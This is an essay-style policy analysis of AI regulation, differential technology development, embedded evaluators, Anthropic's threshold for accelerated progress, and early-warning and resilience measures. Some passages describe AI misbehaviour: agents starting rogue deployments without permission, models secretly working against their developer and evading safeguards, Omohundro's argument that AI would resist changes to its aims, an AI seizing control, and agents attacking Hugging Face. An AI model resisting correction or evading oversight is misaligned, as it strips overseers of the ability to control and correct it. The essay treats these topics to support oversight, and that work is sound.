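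### Bills before Congress

No American law lets the government stop a company from training a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares the three main proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

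| Proposal | Main sponsor | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | One Republican backer so far | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

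Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte had introduced an earlier FRONTIER Act in July, in the week the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face. The bill sorted developers into tiers by size and required all of them to publish transparency reports, according to Hashim.

Requiring approval before release protects customers, but it doesn't cover the risks of using a model before then. A company can use an unreleased model for its own research, and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. Amodei's proposal would apply earlier. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and the regulator could block either. A regulator that can stop a model also needs rules for restarting it. *The Law of Stop* found that current provisions for stopping AI almost entirely neglect this, which leaves officials to invent a procedure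 during a crisis.

Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on the speed of progress. To use that power, officials would need a measure of capability that companies can't easily game, and no such measure exists yet. Most of the act's provisions would also take 18 months to begin, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. *AI 2027* now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher before the end of 2027.

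## Changing the direction of development rather than its speed

Even if no government limits the pace of AI, people can still steer development by changing which technologies arrive first and who controls them. The order can matter a great deal even if every technology eventually arrives. In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg points out that vaccines did not have to come after ocean travel. If vaccines had come first, he argues, they would have prevented the epidemics that swept the Americas after European ships arrived.

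### Amplifying people instead of building minds

Vinge held the inevitability thesis, but he compared the Singularity to an avalanche that people can start with a small push in a place they choose. He suggested pushing towards intelligence amplification, which means raising human abilities with computers, networks and better interfaces. He thought this would be easier than building a separate mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems and researchers could build on a working brain without first understanding it.

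Some of his projects were modest, such as entering teams of people and computers in chess tournaments and designing decision-support programs that take guidance from their users as well as give it. Others were more alarming. He wrote that a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke victims, but that a fast link that added to a person's existing senses might have to be in place while the embryo's brain was forming. He proposed starting with animal embryos.

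Vinge had hoped to show that amplification was clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that he couldn't. One reader warned him that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved over millions of years to be competitive, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human.

Chess players tried his first suggestion. In 1998 Kasparov played another grandmaster in a match where both used computers, and in 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an open tournament that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Amplification may therefore be a stage on the way to separate minds, and it can make them arrive sooner. METR found that most of AI's contribution to Anthropic's faster progress came from AI assisting people.

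In April 2025, Amodei took a similar line to Vinge's in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thought people could change the order in which companies built things, the uses they chose and how they released them. Vinge had doubted that anyone would know the right push, but Amodei proposed that researchers master interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, before models became overwhelmingly powerful. By September 2026 he was also asking companies to slow down.

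### Differential technology development

Amodei's plan is an example of differential technological development, a term that Bostrom (2002) introduced in *Existential Risks*. Bostrom doubted that any ban on a lucrative technology could be completely effective, but thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs and sensors while holding back the development of biological weapons.

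Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) adapted the idea for governments and research funders. The paper sorts technologies into four classes, which the table illustrates for climate change and AI.

| Class | Effect on the risk | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power stations | More capable autonomous agents |
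| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture | Tools for finding and correcting a model's hidden aims |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm from outside | Sea walls | Software repaired before agents can attack it |
| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power | Narrow systems that do one job |

Solar power shows how subsidies can help a substitute become competitive sooner without a ban on the technology it replaces. Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped doubles. If solar power starts out four times as expensive as coal, it needs about 6.2 doublings to match coal's price, because 0.8^6.2 is about a quarter. That takes 19 years if total shipments double every three years, but about nine if subsidies bring in enough buyers to double them every 18 months.

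Germany and other countries subsidised solar power from about 2000, and panel prices fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s. But world coal use reached a record in 2024. A cheap substitute makes it easier to give up a risky technology but doesn't ensure that anyone will.

A defensive technology may have to be in use years before the threat arrives. Sandberg's example is encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's codes. A spy can record a coded message now and read it when such a computer exists. By a rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, a secret is safe only if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to switch to new codes total less than the years until the computer arrives. If secrets must last ten years and switching takes seven, a quantum computer fifteen years away is already a problem. The remedy is to start switching sooner,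 which doesn't require slowing quantum research.

Steering can also succeed without everyone's agreement. Suppose ten funders independently consider a protective technology, and each has a 20% chance of paying for it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But if ten laboratories each independently have a 20% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous technology safe to build, the chance that at least one builds it is also 89%. Sandberg, Bostrom and the philosopher Thomas Douglas called this problem the unilateralist's curse.

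Safety measures added late often fail. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with locks that needed a code. Many officers resented the locks, installation lagged for years, and Sandberg cites a claim that some codes were deliberately set to all zeros.

The approach also requires people to know which technologies are protective. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who had questioned Vinge's ideas in 1998, doubts that they often know this. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looks purely defensive, but a country that can shoot down its enemy's missiles has less to fear from attacking first. Brain-computer interfaces, one of Vinge's hopes, might help people keep up with AI or let companies and governments control people.

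It is hard to decide which technologies are protective. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies to hurry, the latter because it could help defend against self-copying nanomachines. Nielsen suspects few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and thinks the label may depend on which danger people are worried about at the time. He isn't against favoring protective technologies, but wants independent people to keep rechecking which ones qualify.

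### Who controls the defences

Surveillance can reduce some risks by giving a government more power over everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, wants protection that doesn't require this. He calls his approach defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. According to Unchained, he complained that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power". The summary of his 2024 talk *The d/acc Vision* says d/acc includes computer security, defence against disease, and better ways for the public to work out what is true.

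Some of this can attract private money. When Buterin appeared on its podcast, 80,000 Hours advertised a start-up programme for defensive technology that pays founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. But Buterin wrote in January 2025 that "we can't just accelerate the good", and he also supported liability rules and regulation, according to Bitcoinist.

His approach suits vaccines and secure software, which protect more people as more people have them, but it suits powerful AI less well. Decentralised AI, which is also on his list, prevents one company from controlling everybody, but it increases the number of people who could make a disastrous mistake. In the earlier calculation, going from ten laboratories to thirty raises the chance of a mistake from 89% to 99.9%.

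### Technologies that raise demand for workers

Steering can also aim at fairness. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, criticises AI developers for judging systems by how well they replicate people, and argues for systems that support human creativity and cooperation instead. This proposal is close to Vinge's amplification, and is motivated by concern for jobs and democracy.

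In *Steering Technological Progress*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that how much an innovation helps workers depends on whether it complements labour, how much of the cost of the goods involved goes on labour, and how well paid the affected workers are. Their 2020 draft gave intelligent assistants as an example of an innovation that helps workers.

Even a tool that assists workers can reduce the demand for them. Suppose a tool lets translators do twice as much in a day, and the price of translation halves. If customers then buy three times as much translation, translators have more work than before. If customers buy only 50% more, translators have a quarter less work.

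In Korinek and Stiglitz's (2026) model, steering is worth more where social safety nets are less efficient. If a government could redistribute income without waste, it could let companies build whatever produced the most and share out the proceeds. As technology reduces the value of labour, steering at first becomes more useful, but past a critical point its benefits decline and redistribution becomes the better policy. Steering should then aim increasingly at human well-being instead of productivity. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore treat steering towards jobs as a temporary policy, though they give no date for the critical point.

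### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can change a technology easily and cheaply when it is new, but can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time people understood exhaust fumes and congestion, they had built cities around the car.

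Experts can fail to foresee even the military uses of research. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Soviet censors saw no military value in the work and let him publish it, Sandberg writes, and American engineers used a translation to design stealth aircraft.

The dilemma contains a mild version of both meanings of "event horizon". While turning back is still easy, people can't see far ahead, and by the time they can, turning back has become hard.

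Fast progress makes both problems worse. Suppose researchers need two years to measure how an AI model affects schoolchildren. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the leading models will manage tasks about 100 times as long by the time they finish, and the study will describe a model that no school uses. Dependence also builds quickly, because companies sign computing contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars before anyone knows the effects of the models they will train.

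AI can be easier to correct than cars, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user overnight. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Collingridge advised preferring choices that stay easy to correct, which here favours keeping the most powerful models on a company's servers. That conflicts with Buterin's wish for decentralisation.

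Sandberg thinks foresight is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining features, when it improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. Frontier models improve fairly smoothly on measured tasks, which makes foresight easier. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that late steering can also work, and solar power is a good example, since it became cheap more than a century after the first coal power stations opened.

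### Whether institutions set the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that if AI spreads slowly, people have more time to see its effects and change course. They distinguished between AI methods, the applications built with them, and people's adoption of those applications, and expected the full economic and social effects to take decades.

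In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, among whom they count AI chief executives and some of the industry's harshest critics. They also criticise people who treat today's institutions as fixed and try to keep AI out.

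Medicine is the main example Kapoor and colleagues use. AI might speed up drug discovery without shortening clinical trials. If a drug takes twelve years to develop, seven of them in trials, instant discovery would still leave seven years. The next useful step would be to make trials faster, which is work for regulators and hospitals. Kapoor and colleagues think many people notice such a bottleneck and stop there, when they should ask how to reform it.

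They also doubt that AI research is close to being fully automated. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the papers. They want society to put more effort into resilience, its ability to absorb harm and recover, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

Their argument is convincing for hospitals, courts and schools, where people have to change how they work before AI makes much difference. It is weaker for harms that don't require anyone's cooperation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for anyone to adopt them. AI companies can also use new models in their own research immediately, so a slow-moving economy would not prevent an intelligence explosion inside one company. Institutions would then shape the early effects of AI but not control what followed.

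### When safety research speeds up AI

Safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Amodei wrote that better interpretability would allow AI to be used for tasks such as mortgage decisions, where the law requires an explanation, and he hoped it would give Anthropic a commercial advantage. An earlier example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had larger effects. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop this method, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into AI. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, has argued that it sped up AI only modestly, because companies had other ways to make models useful.

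Von Neumann raised a more general objection in 1955, in a passage that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes. He thought the parts of technology were so intertwined that only ending all progress could hold back the dangerous ones. He wrote that attempts to separate secret military science from open science worked for "perhaps half a decade". Half a decade would be of little use for a permanent ban, but it might be enough if it came just before superintelligence.

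Some spillover from safety research into work on AI's abilities is acceptable if safety gains proportionally more. Suppose safety work proceeds at speed s, abilities work proceeds at speed k, and safety work must finish first. A project improves the odds if it raises s by a larger percentage than k. If s is 10 and k is 100, a project that adds 1 to s and 3 to k helps, because it speeds up safety work by 10% and abilities work by only 3%. It would do harm only if it added more than 10 to k. Because safety research is a small field, a project can add much more to k than to s and still help.

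This calculation leaves out two drawbacks. Laws and institutions have less time to adapt whenever AI speeds up, even if safety researchers benefit overall. And a product like ChatGPT can raise k much more by attracting money than through the research itself, an effect that is very hard to estimate in advance.

### Whether superintelligence would undo earlier choices

A superintelligence might quickly redesign whatever people had arranged before it arrived, and some efforts to steer development would then stop mattering. Jobs that companies had designed around human workers would lose their purpose once machines did every task better and more cheaply. Secured software would probably not hold off a far more able attacker, though it could still prevent disasters before a superintelligence arrived.

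Choices about the aims of the first such systems, and about who controls them, are more likely to last. If Omohundro is right, those systems would resist changes to their aims, so early mistakes and early successes would both be hard to undo. This kind of steering matters more if superintelligence is powerful, so the objection does not apply to it.

Changing the direction of development requires tools that don't fully exist yet. In 2025 Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features, patterns that represent particular concepts, in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion. Its researchers could also strengthen a feature, and once made a model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge by doing so. In another experiment, one team hid a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them with interpretability tools.

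He expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He hoped export controls would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. On his dates, though, the tools would arrive more than two years after such AI at best, so even a full two-year lead would not quite close the gap. He thought partial tools would still help, and he set Anthropic the nearer goal of detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

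## Proposals for warning and preparing people in advance

Tools for inspecting powerful AI may arrive after the AI does, so people need as much notice as possible. A warning helps only if someone observes a change, the right people hear about it, and they act differently as a result. Most proposals for AI cover the first two steps in detail but are vague about the third.

| Proposal | What people observe | Who sees it | What it triggers |
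|---|---|---|---|
| Published indicators | How much research a company has handed to AI | Everyone | Nothing automatic |
| Evaluators inside companies | Training runs, internal records, staff | A few outsiders, and the public after redactions | A published report |
| Threshold commitments | The pace of progress, measured or expected | The company | Review by its executives and board |
| Job-loss tiers | The unemployment rate | Everyone | Bigger unemployment benefits, then new taxes and income support |

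### Counting how much research AI does

In March 2025 METR asked the US government to measure how far the leading AI developers had automated their research. Most available figures come from the companies themselves.

The amount of code written is the easiest measure of productivity to count, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that the company's eightfold rise in code per engineer was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Staff surveys measure the gain more directly, but people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers could use AI on a randomly chosen half of their tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging how much the tools help.

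Anthropic relied partly on such a survey in February 2026, when it argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, largely because of evidence that had appeared since. It recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, which change before research is fully automated.

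According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR later saw several candidates at Anthropic, including spending on AI agents over time, how much of the company's progress came from particular staff, and internal documents about research AI had done by itself.

Public releases are a poor guide to the pace of AI progress because companies use their best models internally first. Anyone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace had barely changed. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) drew attention to a more useful date, the day a model becomes available to most of a company's employees. Companies could publish that date for every model without revealing anything about how the model works.

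### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In his September essay, Amodei wanted the evaluators placed inside each company to check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

Anthropic has partly done this. In October six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted information.

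The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations and taking no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of the models.

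OpenAI's version is narrower. Altman had promised the same employee-like access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | It can publish what staff said only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
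| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models OpenAI keeps internal |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed all four but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main point of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers in October. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to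 CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who saw those dismissals have reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

Even good access may not be enough if there are too few auditors. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, wrote that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get teams of examiners. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot, which seems right.

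### Telling the public about loss of control

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that, beyond providing access, developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish assessments promptly, and be open about what evaluators couldn't see and what companies removed. The proposal mostly addresses loss-of-control risk, the danger that people will no longer be able to correct AI systems or shut them down.

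METR had already tried one format for such assessments in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report covers whole companies and is meant to be repeated at intervals, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by keeping its best model unreleased. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission.

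In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra argued that evaluators should publish their evidence along with their verdict. She wrote that companies don't yet make claims about loss of control precise enough to verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure it. Published evidence would let rival labs copy safety methods that work, which they find legally and socially difficult to share privately. It would also bring in independent scientists, who have much less to gain than company staff from going faster, and let readers judge whether an evaluator was competent or merely friendly to the company.

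About 100 experts guided the second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, and 30 countries and international organisations backed it. The report found that experts disagree about loss of control, with some thinking human extinction plausible and others not, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026). The European Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models are evading human oversight.

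An agreed summary like this gives officials from different countries the same starting point, but it takes time to write. If METR's recent trend continues, the leading models will manage tasks about ten times as long by the next annual edition. Two shorter updates had already come out in autumn 2025 because a yearly report was too slow.

### Twice as fast as before

A company can decide in advance that a particular measurement will change what it does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary safety rules, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In the version that took effect in July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when two things are true:

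1. It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The words "or expects" matter because measurements lag. Suppose the pace of progress starts at its old level and doubles every year. A company that measures its average pace over the past twelve months will record a doubling almost six months after the true pace has doubled, when the true pace is already about 2.8 times the old one. A rule based only on measurements would therefore trigger a warning late, and the faster the progress, the more of it would happen before the warning.

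This is what happened in 2026:

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| August, Anthropic's public risk report | AI is speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private version | The best estimate is just under 2, probably a little high, though exceeding 2 is plausible |
| Early November, stock-market filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November, METR | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
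| 10 November, amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold, on the speed it expects from future models and not on what it has observed from current ones |

Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the line on 6 November. That isn't certain, because the rule and METR used different baselines. METR compared the new pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic, whereas the rule uses the fastest earlier period. If that fastest period was 1.3 times as fast as METR's baseline, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5. But METR's evidence stops in October, and the company's expectations also count under the rule.

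Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring the threshold met before it had to. But a rule based on expectation leaves the decision to the company's own forecasters, whose work outsiders can't see. The company also told investors it had not always noticed big accelerations promptly and might miss them in future, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

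It is also unclear what the threshold requires Anthropic to do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reviewed version 3.0 of the policy, which predates July's. He found that it included regular risk reports, a safety roadmap, and points at which senior executives, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could veto a big advance. He called it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because the company can change any of it at any time.

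In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including the tests that would warn of danger, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without those detailed warning tests, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024 and that the current version defined the capability thresholds for level four. It is easy to promise to act at a threshold that looks far away, and people can't tell whether the promise will be kept until they reach it.

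### Rehearsing the future

Scenario writers work out what might happen in enough detail for readers to notice where they would be unprepared. They can do this without waiting for an indicator to change.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the scenario *AI 2027* in steps of a few months, asking each time what would most plausibly happen next. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take roles such as the American president, the head of an AI company or the AI itself, and make decisions as events unfold. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and one in which the leading company slows down.

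This method forces people to be specific. Someone playing the government has to decide what to do on a particular day, with incomplete information, about a model she has only just heard of, rather than say that the government would step in. The scenario also reached a wider audience than most policy papers, and Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it.

The detail that makes a scenario vivid also makes it unlikely to come true. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Yet readers tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one. The forecast dates behind *AI 2027* have moved repeatedly since its publication, so the scenario is more useful for rehearsing responses than for predicting when events will happen.

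The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what its writers would like governments to do, including the five-year pause agreed between the United States and China. A supplement compares it with other plans and gives each author's guess at how likely each plan is. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* recounts that when more than 1,200 AI company employees signed July's petition, Kokotajlo published new odds that were noticeably more hopeful. He stressed that they were guesses, but publishing them let readers see which events changed his mind.

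An exercise can identify the right weakness but lead to little change. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed their response to a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country was not ready for a severe one. The government didn't publish the findings until October 2020, months into the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Problems that can't wait for AI's help

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, both at Forethought, examined the idea that people might reasonably leave the hard problems to superhuman AI if it is coming. They argued that AI able to do research could fit a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people would still think, vote and negotiate at their usual speed. If events moved ten times as fast, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours.

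They called the resulting decisions "grand challenges". These include new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who can replace loyal soldiers with machines that obey them, a scramble for resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. They thought people could put off some of these decisions until better AI could advise them, but that others couldn't wait.

- **The danger comes before the help.** An AI that seizes control, or a small group that uses AI to seize a government, could act before anyone else has trustworthy AI advisers. Once that happens, whoever took control decides who gets the advice.
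- **The preparation takes human time.** People need years to build institutions, negotiate treaties and train officials. Better advice would shorten only part of that.
- **The opportunity closes.** Countries can agree more easily on how to share resources in space while nobody knows who will be able to reach them first. The same goes for the legal status of digital minds, because companies will resist any change once they have built businesses on owning them.

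This is a useful way to sort problems, and it doesn't depend much on dates. But it assumes that AI advice will eventually be good and that people will be able to tell. If they can't tell, more problems belong on the list of those that can't wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse's list is also too long for governments to work on everything at once, and they gave more reasons for including items than for ranking them.

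### Jobs and incomes

Losing a job to AI is a more ordinary danger, and governments already have tools for it. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, June 2026) proposes a response in three stages. Governments should first collect much better data on which jobs AI is displacing, because they can see records that companies can't. They should then slow the losses with tax breaks for employers who keep their staff, training grants and wage insurance. If demand for labour fell permanently, they would need to provide long-term income support, such as a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

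Wage insurance makes up part of the difference when someone has to take a worse-paid job. If a worker goes from $80,000 to $50,000 and the insurance covers half the loss, she gets $15,000 a year for a limited period. The United States has tried it on a small scale for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that it got them back to work sooner and roughly paid for itself. Those workers had other jobs to go to, though, and wage insurance would help much less if AI were also taking most of those other jobs.

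Anthropic published a framework alongside the essay that ties government measures to the unemployment rate. At around 10%, the government would expand unemployment insurance and help with basic needs. If the rate rose above historic highs, the government would turn to new taxes and redistribution, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The unemployment rate is the clearest trigger in any of the proposals because it is an official, public statistic. But it responds late, misses people who stop looking for work or accept lower pay, and may only weakly reflect graduates who never get a first job.

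The payments also require systems that can handle a surge in claims. In spring 2020, American unemployment rose from under 4% to almost 15% in two months. Congress raised benefits quickly, but many people waited weeks or months for the money because states processed claims on decades-old software. A government that wants to pay people when unemployment reaches 10% has to fix the software while unemployment is low.

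Amodei also wanted compulsory third-party testing of the most powerful models, with the government able to block a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

### How warnings fail

Companies redact the most telling evidence. McCandlish's defence, that it would show rivals how to go faster, has some merit. If AI that speeds up research is dangerous, a detailed account of how to build it is dangerous too. But that is no reason to withhold the result. Brinsa reports METR's view that readers of the August risk report would have learned more from "roughly two" than from "less than two", and that wording would not have revealed the method. Inspectors with a legal right to see everything could read the full evidence in confidence, and Mowshowitz suggested that Congress subpoena it.

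Forecasts can also intensify the race they warn about. In the late 1950s American politicians wrongly warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. The Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles in 1961, fewer than the United States. In AI, the same fact can alarm the public and attract investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that its core business plan is for AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. Publishing evidence that the method works will encourage competitors. But withholding the evidence would hardly stop them, since the leading labs are all attempting the same thing, and only the public would be left uninformed.

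False alarms make people trust later warnings less. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode when a company calls a model dangerous. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found a similar effect in a 2009 study of American tornado warnings, with more deaths in areas that had more false alarms. Frequent checks make a false alarm more likely over time. If an indicator is checked quarterly and has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in five years is 64%. It helps to match the response to the level of confidence in the warning. A weak signal might bring in more inspectors, and only a strong one should stop a training run.

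The hardest problem is that people often fail to act on good warnings. Silicon Valley Bank had the kind of supervisors that Amodei takes as his model. When it collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from them, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had legal powers but were slow to use them. Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have no such powers, so they can publish a report but must rely on someone else to act on it.

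### Preparing without a forecast

People can also strengthen defences that would be useful whatever happens. Kapoor and colleagues call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI. It includes repairing software, spotting new diseases early, keeping hospitals and power grids running when computers fail, and making sure governments can get money to people quickly. Most of these would help in an ordinary pandemic or recession, so a government that wrongly expected an intelligence explosion would not have wasted the money.

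Resilience also addresses the problem of timing. A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Anthropic went from "not yet" to "met" in about three months. The SAFE AI Act, if Congress passed it, would take 18 months to come into force. No current indicator gives that much notice with any confidence, so slow measures have to start before the warning. Warnings should be kept for things people can do in weeks, such as delaying a training run or moving staff to security.

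But resilience still requires some forecasting. Nobody can prepare for everything, so choosing to spend on vaccines instead of software means guessing which danger is closer. Resilience also helps least in the worst case. Backup systems help a hospital survive a cyberattack and recover, but recovery may be impossible if people permanently lose control of AI. To prevent that, people have to stop or correct the system before it is too capable, and only those who know what is happening inside AI companies could judge when that will be.
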